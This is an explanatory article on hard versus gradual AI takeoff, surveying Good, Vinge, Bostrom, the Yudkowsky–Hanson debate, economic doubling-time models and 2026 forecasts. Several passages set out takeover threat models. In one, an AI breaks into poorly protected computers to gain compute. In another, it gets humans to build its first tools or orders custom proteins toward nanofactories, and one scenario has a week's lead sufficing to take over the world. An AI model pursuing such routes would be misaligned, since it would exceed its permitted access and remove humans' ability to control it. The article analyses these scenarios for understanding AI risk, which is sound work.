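# Hard takeoff: why a sudden technological singularity seems strange, and whether it is physically possible

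## What hard and gradual takeoff mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to predict beforehand. Writers disagree about how long it would last. In a hard takeoff, AI passes from roughly human ability to superintelligence (ability far beyond the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) within hours, days or months. In a gradual takeoff, the same transition takes years or decades. Some sources use "fast" for hard, and "soft" or "slow" for gradual. These terms do not always refer to the same lengths of time. Under one well-known definition, a "slow" takeoff ends with the world economy doubling in a single year.

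### Origins of the idea

The word "singularity" came into the discussion through *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the accelerating pace of technology and of changes in how people live. He wrote that this trend gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He gave the subject one sentence, which does not mention machine intelligence.

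Alan Turing had already raised that possibility in 1951. He thought it probable that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism that most later writers rely on. Suppose a machine can far surpass even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before the end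 of the twentieth century.

That date was wrong, but the argument does not depend on it. Good argued that each machine can produce a better one, but his reasoning does not establish how much better the successor is or how long each round of improvement takes (the generation time). The loop produces a hard takeoff if the improvements are large and the generation time is short, but it could run for decades if the improvements are small or the generation time is long.

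Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, linked the word "singularity" to the mechanism. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) observed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge thought the essence was the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, without which the world would only get a glut of technical riches. He listed four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away.

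Vinge expected a fast takeoff by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt to new problems no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such trials at far higher speeds would outpace humans by a comparable margin. He expected the trigger to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers responsible, and wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. He admitted that he had only analogies to go on. They make a large acceleration plausible, but they don't show whether it would take a day, a month or ten years.

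By the 2000s the one word covered several ideas. In an essay for MIRI (2007), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky separated three:

- accelerating change, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, where technology follows smooth curves that allow fairly precise forecasts;
- the event horizon, Vinge's idea, where nobody can predict what minds smarter than their own will do;
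- the intelligence explosion, the idea of Good and of Yudkowsky himself, where minds improve minds in a feedback loop.

These ideas support one another in their moderate forms, but Yudkowsky pointed out that their strong forms tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's curves to 2099 assumes that the world after superintelligence is predictable and that superintelligence would not make progress depart from those curves.

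Hard takeoff is closest in meaning to intelligence explosion, but the terms are not interchangeable. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, notes that self-improvement could be gradual, at least at first. It adds that a hard takeoff could also happen without self-improvement, because ordinary work by human researchers might produce a big enough leap.

### How fast is "hard"?

In a conference talk twelve years after his NASA paper, Vinge (2005) defined a soft takeoff as a transition that takes years and whose exact beginning and end may be open to debate. Something like that debate has begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that humanity is now living through the singularity, according to *Что такое технологическая сингулярность и почему о ней снова заговорили* (2026), an explainer from the Russian popular-science site Hi-News.ru.

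Vinge defined a hard takeoff as one that takes "perhaps less than 100 hours", or about four days, and has no obvious precursors. He thought its onset would resemble a natural disaster, or a literal explosion, more than a social or technological change. Any warning signs would be like those before an avalanche or an earthquake, and it might be impossible to plan for rationally. He imagined it starting as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup, or at the chaotic climax of an arms race. He found it very hard to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, though he saw many reasons for hope about a soft one.

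Vinge's hard takeoff is comparable to a disaster because it is short and comes without warning. These properties are separate, since a war can be short and still follow years of visible preparation. Together they leave people little chance to respond. The figure of 100 hours is much less certain than the rest of the definition, and Vinge gives no calculation for it in his slides.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a finer scale in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter in question, he distinguished:

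- fast takeoff, from minutes to days;
- moderate takeoff, over months or years;
- slow takeoff, over decades or centuries.

Bostrom's moderate band includes some hard takeoffs and some gradual ones. He would call both a four-month transition and a four-year transition moderate, although the first is hard and the second is gradual.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom also proposed a simple equation for what sets the speed:

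rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Better diet and public health raise human intelligence with steeply diminishing returns, so their recalcitrance climbs. Organisations are also recalcitrant, since people put vast effort into improving them and the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. Computer hardware may be much less recalcitrant, because a project with money can buy more of it.

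The important change comes at what Bostrom called the crossover, the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mostly from its own work rather than outsiders' work. An ordinary technology can be far from crossover, as an example in the reading-group guide shows. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its employees spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, so the company saves 0.05% of its time and makes its next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast, which is a negligible gain. If Google's products did nearly all of its employees' work, making those products 10% better would speed up the next round of improvement by close to 10%.

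Simple mathematics shows why crossover matters so much. For simplicity, we assume that a single number, *I*, can measure the system's intelligence.

- If effort and recalcitrance both stay constant, *I* rises by the same amount every year, in a straight line.
- If the system supplies the effort, so that effort is proportional to *I*, and recalcitrance stays constant, then growth is exponential and *I* doubles at regular intervals.
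- If effort is proportional to *I* and recalcitrance falls as *I* rises (as 1/*I*, say), each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The equation then gives an infinite value at a finite date, a singularity in the mathematician's sense. A real system would run into physical limits first.
- If effort is proportional to *I* but recalcitrance rises just as quickly, the two cancel and the line is straight again.

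Self-improvement can therefore lead to an explosion or to slow, steady progress, depending on whether the system gets better at finding improvements faster than they get harder to find. Bostrom expected the effort put into improvement to grow during the transition, first because success would attract investment and then because the system would contribute to its own improvement. He also thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, was likely to fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

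The guide's author was not persuaded. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot be evidence for any particular speed. The argument depends on the assumption that a human-level system would either grow explosively before crossover or already be close to it. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued at length over much the same assumption. Another objection from the group's discussion was that developers would probably use up the easy gains Bostrom expected at human level, such as letting the AI read the whole internet, before reaching that level. This has since happened with language models, which were trained on much of the internet's text while still far below human ability. The objection removes one source of a sudden jump but does not affect the feedback loop.

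### Doubling time

Growth of this kind is easiest to compare by its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how quickly robots and factories might multiply, gives the example of a factory worth $1 billion that produces $1 billion of new machinery and buildings each year. After one year there is $2 billion of machinery and buildings, so the doubling time is one year. If the factory produces only $0.5 billion a year, the doubling time is two years, or somewhat less if the first year's machines are used for production in the second.

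After a time *t*, a stock with doubling time *T* has multiplied by 2 to the power *t*/*T*. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, or roughly a thousand. By Forethought's figure, the number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes sixty years. With a doubling time of one year it takes ten years, and with a doubling time of one month it takes ten months. Economic growth rates can also be converted to doubling times. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and one growing at 30% a year doubles in about two years and eight months.

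Takeoff can also be defined by how quickly the economy doubles, which avoids having to say what counts as superintelligence. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has set out this definition and compared it with history. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far above the world economy's current rate, so a slow takeoff would give some notice before growth became extremely fast.

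AI Impacts searched the historical record for exceptions to this four-to-one pattern, meaning times when output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. The only candidates it found were one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another most likely between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Growth has sped up a great deal since then without breaking the pattern again. This is a reason to expect some warning in the economic figures, although all the precedents come from economies in which humans did the thinking.

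Under Christiano's definition, a "slow" takeoff can also be quick by any everyday standard, because speed and continuity are different properties. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compared such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but too steep to ski. Christiano's own forecast has since become steep. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months.

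### Two clocks

Much confusion about takeoff comes from using one timescale for two processes: the improvement of AI itself, and the change that AI brings about in the world's factories, hospitals, power stations and armies. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, called them "capabilities takeoff" and "impact takeoff". Vinge's 100 hours covers the whole transition, with no separate figure for the physical world. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a policy analysis from autumn 2026, uses only the timescale of capabilities and describes an intelligence explosion as compressing years of AI progress into months or less.

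For example, suppose a company fully automates its AI research on 1 January. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, while building a new chip factory takes years. By the end of December the company could have trained four generations of AI, each designed by the one before. If four generations are enough to reach superintelligence, the capabilities takeoff is over within the year, but a chip factory begun on 1 January is still under construction. The superintelligence runs on chips from existing factories, and the world's roads, power stations and robots are much the same as they were a year earlier.

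AI software can scale up faster than robots because it can be copied. Forethought points out that a developer that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies of it at once, whereas a company that has perfected a humanoid robot needs years to manufacture millions.

Davidson's own estimates follow this pattern. He thought the step from AGI (AI able to do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional) to superintelligence would probably take less than a year. But he expected the move from AI that does 20% of the economy's tasks to AI that does more than 95% to take around ten years, provided the AI does what people want. His reasons had little to do with physics: new technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, workers whose jobs are at risk will resist, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions. An AI that ignored human wishes would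 not have to wait for any of that, and Davidson expected its impact to arrive faster than the gain in capabilities. The lags in the chip example could also shrink if better AI finds quicker ways to build.

People who seem to agree about AI may have different timelines in mind. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI risk expect AGI very soon but a transformed world only much later. She proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics will make in each calendar year once AI can do all their intellectual work. One or two years would mean hardly any takeoff in the physical world, however capable the AI was.

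Dan Williams (2026) makes a similar separation in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He divides the outlook now common among people who work on AI safety into claims that AI will automate its own development, that superintelligence will follow quickly, and that the world will change radically soon after. Each claim is about both where AI is heading and how fast, and someone can consistently accept the speed of one and doubt the speed of another.

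### Three senses of "possible"

Whether a hard takeoff is possible depends on what "possible" means. Something is physically possible if no law of nature forbids it. It is possible as engineering if people or machines have a workable way to achieve it with their existing tools and materials. It is possible in the time claimed if they could finish that work within the hours, months or years in question. Each of these requires the one before it, but does not follow from it. For example, nuclear reactors were physically possible in the Stone Age, but people had no workable way to build them.

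Spaceflight shows that whether a technology is physically possible, how to build it, and when it will arrive are separate questions. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, recounts how Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. He derived an equation for rocket motion and calculated that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen would leave the engine fast enough, while gunpowder would not. That settled the physical question and pointed to an engineering route, but his equation didn't show when spaceflight would happen. The first rocket reached space 41 years later, after other people had done the engineering. Arthur C. Clarke's plan to relay radio and telephone signals around the world from three satellites in fixed positions above the equator was about 19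 years early.

Epoch AI concedes that it picked these cases because they turned out to be right, and that a full list of such proposals, including the failures, might look much less impressive. Even the successes show only that a route exists given enough resources.

A hard takeoff has to happen within a short time, so it must be possible in the third sense. People arguing about it often show only that it is possible in the first sense. For instance, they observe that no law of physics rules out molecular machines, then assume that a superintelligence would have them within a year or two. Epoch AI suggests the more laborious method of defining one technology concretely, stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what physical equipment they control, and then estimating how long development would take. It could name only one person who had done this in public, Damon Binder,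 in his work on energy production after AGI.

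## The case for a transition in days or months

Anyone who expects a hard takeoff has to explain how an AI could go from human-level thinking to far better thinking in months or less, and how it could then change the physical world nearly as fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for both in 2008, in an online debate with Robin Hanson that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast.

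In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he expected some AI to become far smarter than anything else around over weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. He expected it to then quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop, probably including molecular manufacturing, in which programmed nanoscale machines build things by placing atoms or molecules. He thought most programs that can modify themselves would improve only a little and then stop.

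### Recursion

Yudkowsky thought self-improvement differs from ordinary progress because its results affect how fast it continues. He called this recursion, and *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) explains it with an investment analogy. If someone buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, spending the payments gives them a one-time rise in income, while continually reinvesting them makes their wealth grow exponentially. A program that optimises its own code once and finds nothing further to change is like the investor who spends the payments.

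Yudkowsky used computer chips to show the difference between a weak loop and a strong one. Engineers at the chip maker Intel already used computers to design computers. He did not think a lack of computing power was holding them back, so he guessed that giving them machines from ten years in the future would barely help, perhaps cutting the time chips took to double in power from eighteen months to seventeen.

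He then imagined that the engineers were themselves software, running on the chips they designed. The first doubling in chip speed would take eighteen months. The engineers would then think twice as fast, so the second would take nine months and the third four and a half. The tenth would take about a day. Any number of doublings would fit into three years, whereas ten at the ordinary pace take fifteen. Yudkowsky offered this only as an illustration, but it shows how a process that begins at a human pace could speed up until each step takes days.

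Yudkowsky's example assumes that robotic hands and sensors speed up along with the engineers' minds. If each new generation of chips instead took six months to make, however fast the engineers thought, ten doublings would take at least five years. Software improvements avoid this delay.

### Fizzle or explosion

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a self-reinforcing process should either die out or accelerate sharply. It would grow steadily over decades only if improvements got harder to find at exactly the right rate, through every change in software and hardware, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

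A commenter objected that the growth rate can take any value, so no natural line separates fast from slow, and asked why nobody had estimated the rate. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky defended the keyhole by arguing that humans would experience only a narrow band of speeds as gradual, and that an AI's progress would probably fall outside that band, either too slow to matter or too fast to follow.

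That would be a good reason if the speed didn't depend on people. Another commenter pointed out that people would do all the early work of improving the AI, possibly for many years, and that the AI would rely on them to build its parts for some time after that. So the keyhole argument is weak for the period before AI does most of its own development, and stronger afterwards.

### Possible sources of a sudden jump

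Yudkowsky also expected a jump once an AI could do AI theory well enough to, for example, rewrite a standard textbook on the subject. From then on, each advance in its understanding would help it reach the next. The ability to edit its own code would not be enough. He thought the ability to do AI theory would appear at around human level, but did not fully trust that intuition. One commenter replied that if an AI has to be so capable before it takes off, the world might get years or decades of warning.

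Spare hardware could cause a jump without any new insight. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI that runs on 1,000 processors and improves so slowly that the changes it has already planned will take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly protected computers across the internet, or rents more, and gets 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the planned changes will take five years instead of fifty. Every later improvement also runs on all the new hardware, so the process may speed up further. Yudkowsky compared this to piling up uranium, where the atoms behave as they did before but the chain reaction sustains itself above a certain amount.

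He also thought people were using their existing chips badly. Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. If someone discovered how to think efficiently on such hardware, high-quality thought might suddenly run much faster than it does in a brain.

Proponents of a fast transition cite chimpanzees as evidence that a small change in a mind can make a great difference. Humans share 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees, by Yudkowsky's figure, and the two brains have similar overall anatomy, yet only humans developed sophisticated technology. Perhaps a few final changes turned an ape's brain into a general-purpose one, and an AI could cross a similar threshold. Greater numbers do not make up for such a change, since four chimpanzees together have about as much brain volume as one human but cannot do one human's work.

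Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion. The two lineages separated long enough ago for many adaptations to build up, so the human advantage could be the sum of many small steps. AI programmers may also follow a very different path from evolution. Even if the threshold is real, the comparison doesn't show how quickly an AI would cross it. Our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold. Yudkowsky expected AI to be faster because it might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

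### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky did not believe anyone could calculate the course of a hard takeoff, because there would be too many jumps and bottlenecks. A commenter asked how he could then say it might take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky gave no figures in reply.

In 2013, Yudkowsky set out the problem more formally in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. It concerns the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a system gains by applying its existing ability to improving itself. In *New report*, the post announcing the report, he asked whether this process would die out or grow explosively, and he hoped economists would help find the answer.

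A simplified version of the question uses one number, *k*. Suppose each improvement makes possible *k* further improvements of the same size.

- If *k* is 0.5, one improvement leads to a total gain of 2, counting the original, and then the process stops.
- If *k* is 0.9, the total gain is 10.
- If *k* is 1.1, each round brings 10% more than the last, and the fiftieth brings more than a hundred times as much as the first.

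A small difference in *k* near 1 thus separates a modest gain from an explosion. The speed also depends on how long each generation takes. Fifty generations take under two months if each lasts a day, but fifty years if each lasts a year.

Yudkowsky looked for evidence about these returns in human evolution. In *New report* he proposed that our brains grew because additional brain tissue was becoming more useful to our ancestors, presumably as evolution found better ways to wire it. The more obvious inference from our large brains is that more brain adds intelligence at some fixed rate. If his proposal is right, better software makes hardware more valuable, which is some support for rising returns, but it doesn't establish whether *k* would be above 1 for an AI.

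### From computers to the physical world

However intelligent a program is, it can make a solar panel only with machines it can control or people who will do what it asks. Yudkowsky discussed production in *Total Nano Domination* (2008), partly in response to a challenge from Hanson.

Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s that it could use to build better ones. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. As Hanson and Yudkowsky discuss in their debate, this looked like an ideal start for a small group that improves itself until it overtakes everyone else. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

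Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, since better software did not make his engineers much faster. He also argued that Engelbart depended on suppliers, buying chips from one company and electricity from another, and could not improve either. A molecular factory would need suppliers much less. It could take atoms from its surroundings, build solar cells for energy, and make more factories like itself. All its improvements would then feed back into its own growth.

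In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky imagined a hundred groups trying to build such a machine, with one succeeding a week before the rest. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, had calculated that some kinds of self-copying machine could spread across the Earth in two days, so a week's lead might be enough to take over the world.

Yudkowsky then raised several objections to this himself. The winners would still need weapons or some other means of control, and those take a great deal of design work. Self-replication also comes in degrees. A factory might make 99% of its own parts but still need one expensive computer chip for each copy, so the factories could multiply only as fast as someone supplied the chips. Rival countries would probably reach 50%, 90% and 99% at similar times, and none would suddenly gain a decisive advantage. He was willing to believe that nanotechnology would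 develop gradually, mainly because designing and debugging products would still be difficult after manufacturing became easy.

Yudkowsky thought the danger would return once fast minds had access to fast factories. He imagined uploads (human minds running as software) on molecular computers at 10,000 times normal speed. An hour would give them about a year to think, which they might use to make themselves ten times faster. The next hour would then give them more than ten years. He said he didn't really believe in this scenario either, because he expected someone to build a dangerous AI on such computers first. He argued more generally that small leads matter more when a new design can go into production at once. Today, a laboratory that improves a battery by 50% has to wait for someone to build a factory.

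In both the upload scenario and the earlier race, humans develop molecular manufacturing, so the essay doesn't explain how an AI would get there from ordinary industry. Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), addressed this in a series on the singularity that he and Mijic wrote for the magazine *GOOD*. Responding to people who thought a superintelligence would have to work at the pace of the humans around it, he argued that it could bypass human industry by using robotics or synthetic biology to create machines that copy themselves. The most powerful kind would be a nanofactory, a system of nanoscale machines able to make all its own parts. With sunlight for power and natural gas as raw material, it could make houses and medical equipment thousands of times more cheaply than present methods can.

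As evidence that such machines were close, Anissimov cited RepRap, a 3D printer from the University of Bath that can print most of its own parts. It needs people to assemble it and suppliers for its computer chips. Yudkowsky described the same partial replication, also with the chip missing. Anissimov gave no figure for speed, but wrote that with superintelligence, self-replication and nanoscale production together, it would be hard to put a limit on how quickly the world could change.

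### What the physical half assumes

The two arguments rest on similar premises, though they take different ones for granted.

| Premise | Minds or matter? | *Total Nano Domination* | Anissimov and Mijic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mind much faster or better than a human's exists | Minds | Needed only for the scenario with uploads | Assumed |
| It can design machines that work without long experiments | Both | Needed for weapons and other products | Needed for the nanofactory itself |
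| It can get a first physical tool | Matter, and human cooperation | Human groups build it in the race; it already exists in the scenario with uploads | Needed; robots or synthetic biology might serve |
| Production can copy itself from raw materials and energy | Matter | Needed | Needed |
| Each round of copying is quick | Matter | Needed, within days | Needed, with no figure given |

A better mind might be able to design things without long experiments by learning more from the same data. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky suggested that humans make poor use of the experimental results they already have. But some answers may not be in the existing data at all. A commenter on *Total Nano Domination* asked how much research time goes into thinking and how much into simulations and experiments, and whether faster minds would get results from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near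 Geneva, any sooner. If a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of experiments that can't be sped up, a mind a million times faster than ours would still need about a year to finish it.

Yudkowsky has mostly suggested that an AI would get its first physical tool through people. In a passage quoted in *Johannes C. Mayer comments on Being at peace with Doom*, he says that the easiest way for an AI with internet access to build things is to get humans to do the early work, and that the AI no longer needs them once nanofactories exist. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes a more specific route, in which the AI orders custom proteins over the internet and receives them within 72 hours. The proteins would form a simple machine, which would build a better one.

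The 72 hours allow a rough calculation. Each round of designing, ordering and testing takes at least three days. If the first design works, the AI has its tool within the week. If it needs ten rounds, it takes a month, and a hundred rounds take ten months. The length of this step therefore depends on how many designs fail, and intelligence alone may not determine that.

Even some nanotechnology enthusiasts have disputed the last two premises. Anissimov predicted elsewhere that the first nanofactories would lead to a "near-exponential flood" of others. In reply, the Foresight Institute's *The first nanofactories* compared an early nanofactory to ENIAC, an electronic computer from 1946 that hardly anyone could use. It argued that skilled scientists would need thousands of steps to get one product out of such a nanofactory, which would probably break down before copying itself, and that decades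 of better models would have to follow. This is a good objection if humans operate the machines, but it is weaker against a superintelligence, which could redesign each model much faster, although it would still have to build and test them. Whether such machines are physically possible is a separate question.

### The case in 2026

*Foom & Doom 1*, an essay about these older scenarios, describes a typical one in which a small team's AI goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, with very little computing power. The current argument starts with large companies whose AI already does part of their research. Anthropic reported that its AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

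On 28 September 2026, GovAI published a paper on what would happen if that share kept rising. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The news site Axios covered the paper in Olson (2026), *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

The mechanism is the one Good described, with numbers added. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. A company can run many copies of an AI at once, so automating this work could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would then help build better successors. This resembles Yudkowsky's argument about spare hardware, in which the number of capable minds rises suddenly because the chips to run them already exist. GovAI adds that a modest lead in AI could become a decisive one, much as Yudkowsky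 had feared for nanotechnology.

The authors say that an explosion is far from certain. According to Olson, they list several things that could prevent one: too little computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and long training runs. They still think preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback loop could overcome some of these. Several authors can see inside the leading companies, so their agreement is good reason to take the mechanism seriously, but it cannot replace measurements of the loop's strength.

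Clark (2026), who helps run an AI company, had reached a similar view some months before. He wrote in *Automating AI Research* that he had reluctantly come to expect full automation of AI research, followed by a future that would be nearly impossible to forecast. This is the same idea as Vinge's event horizon.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more abruptly. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030, as he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He cited a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

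His main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the subject. AI is still much better at proving things than at asking deep new questions. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants a method that works and can test whether it does. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes researchers could have found it two years earlier by combining existing ideas. Current AI is good at that kind of persistent searching.

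Patel answered his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One reader who used AI every day at work said he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and noted that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit his videos. But he thinks an AI with a narrow talent for AI research could produce successors with general abilities.

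Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing what to measure is most of the difficulty, since an AI can learn to score well without becoming more capable. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods that succeed on one task also tend to work on others, as the transformer did after it was first used for translation.

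Wu also doubted that AI could supply the necessary training data. Patel had helped fund a study of the first stage of training, in which models learn from large amounts of text. It found that better data explained more of the progress from 2019 to 2026 than better model designs did. Most of the gains came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers do now and AI might therefore automate. This answers Wu's point about data better than her point about measurement. A measure can stop working once an AI optimises hard for it, and finding a replacement takes time.

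### From hours to months

The claimed speeds have come down since 2008, when Yudkowsky spoke of weeks or hours. GovAI writes of months or less, and in the fastest scenario Olson mentions, a year's advances take weeks. Patel expects a single year to bring as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. None of these later accounts relies on a transition lasting hours or days. One practical reason is that each new leading model needs about three months of training. An AI could improve within hours or days only by changing itself without a full new training run.

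Patel's forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* is on the border between a hard and a gradual takeoff. He thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. After roughly another year of accelerated progress, it would be at least as good as the best experts in every field. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, if superintelligence means being far better than all of them.

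Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

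Robots and nanotechnology play a much smaller role in these arguments than they did in 2008. The feedback loop is AI research done on computers. The dangers GovAI names include cyberattacks on infrastructure, AI-enabled pandemics and the loss of human control, none of which requires a nanofactory. Forethought, which does study physical growth, expects it to begin with AI directing human workers, followed by robots that can replace them and then nanotechnology. So the 2026 case doesn't depend on most of the premises about matter, but its timescale of months applies only to AI itself. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to make robots fold laundry at roughly human speed.

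## The case for a transition over years or decades

Many people who expect a gradual takeoff still think AI will change the world faster than anything in history, but they doubt that the change could be over within days or months. Some base this doubt on the record of economic growth. Others point out that progress comes from many people and companies at once, or that experiments take time however fast anyone thinks.

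### Hanson's growth modes

Ten years before debating Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson studied whether the world economy had ever sped up suddenly, and whether it might do so again. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. There are no economic records for most of that time, so the figures are based mainly on population estimates and the assumption that people lived close to subsistence.

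He found that three periods of steady growth, which he called growth modes, fit the data well:

- hunting, when output doubled about every 224,000 years;
- farming, which took over around 5000 BC and had a doubling time of about 900 years;
- industry, with a doubling time of 6.3 years.

The real economy was doubling only about every 15 years when he wrote. In his model, this was because the change from farming to industry was still under way.

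Each growth mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next one is faster by a similar factor, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought this might happen within a century.

Even then, the change would take several years to develop. In Hanson's illustration, growth first picks up noticeably in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040. He also observed that many activities grow much faster than the economy around them, but they nearly always slow down as they run into the limits of its total size. Very rarely, one changes the economy so deeply that everything else speeds up to match. This is a reason to doubt that a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world.

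The estimate of weeks depends heavily on the choice of model. Hanson also tried a simpler model, in which industrial growth arrived in two smaller steps, and it fit the data almost as well. If the next change resembles one of those steps, the economy will double every year or every four years. Hanson preferred the model that gives weeks, but it did worse when he used only data up to 1900 to predict growth in the twentieth century. It predicted a 22-fold rise in output, the simpler model predicted a 35-fold rise, and the actual rise was 37-fold. Growth may also have accelerated continuously rather than through separate modes, as Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out.

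### Hall's revision

In 2009, the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall wrote a series of essays on the singularity for the Foresight Institute. One of them, *Singularity, part 2*, discusses another of Hanson's papers, which found that growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. Hanson calculated that another jump in that range would cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by these factors gives three weeks to three months, so he seems to have started from the 6.3-year doubling time in his model.

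Hall found this hard to believe, partly because continuing the pattern would make the economy infinite by a fixed date, which is physically impossible. Suppose that each era lasts for ten doublings and that the economy grows 60 times faster in each era than in the last. An era with a 15-year doubling time lasts 150 years, the next two and a half years, the one after that 15 days, and the one after that six hours. Even an endless series of these eras would take less than 153 years.

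Hall avoided this problem by letting the jumps shrink. The jump of 60 was about a quarter of the jump of 250, so he made the next one about a quarter of 60, or 15. That would cut the doubling time from 15 years to one and raise annual growth from about 5% to between 70% and 100%. Continuing the series gives one more jump of about four and then almost none, so growth would settle at a high but finite rate.

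Hall reached the same figure by another route. He thought each jump in economic growth followed a change in how people handle information, and that the speed of that change predicted how fast the economy would later grow. The number of scientific papers had doubled every 15 years since the 1700s, long before the economy doubled that quickly. Computers and the internet double in around a year, so by his reasoning the next economy would too. Hall called his estimate a "shot in the dark". The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but the whole series depends on a single ratio between two jumps, and he had no figures for how information spread before farming.

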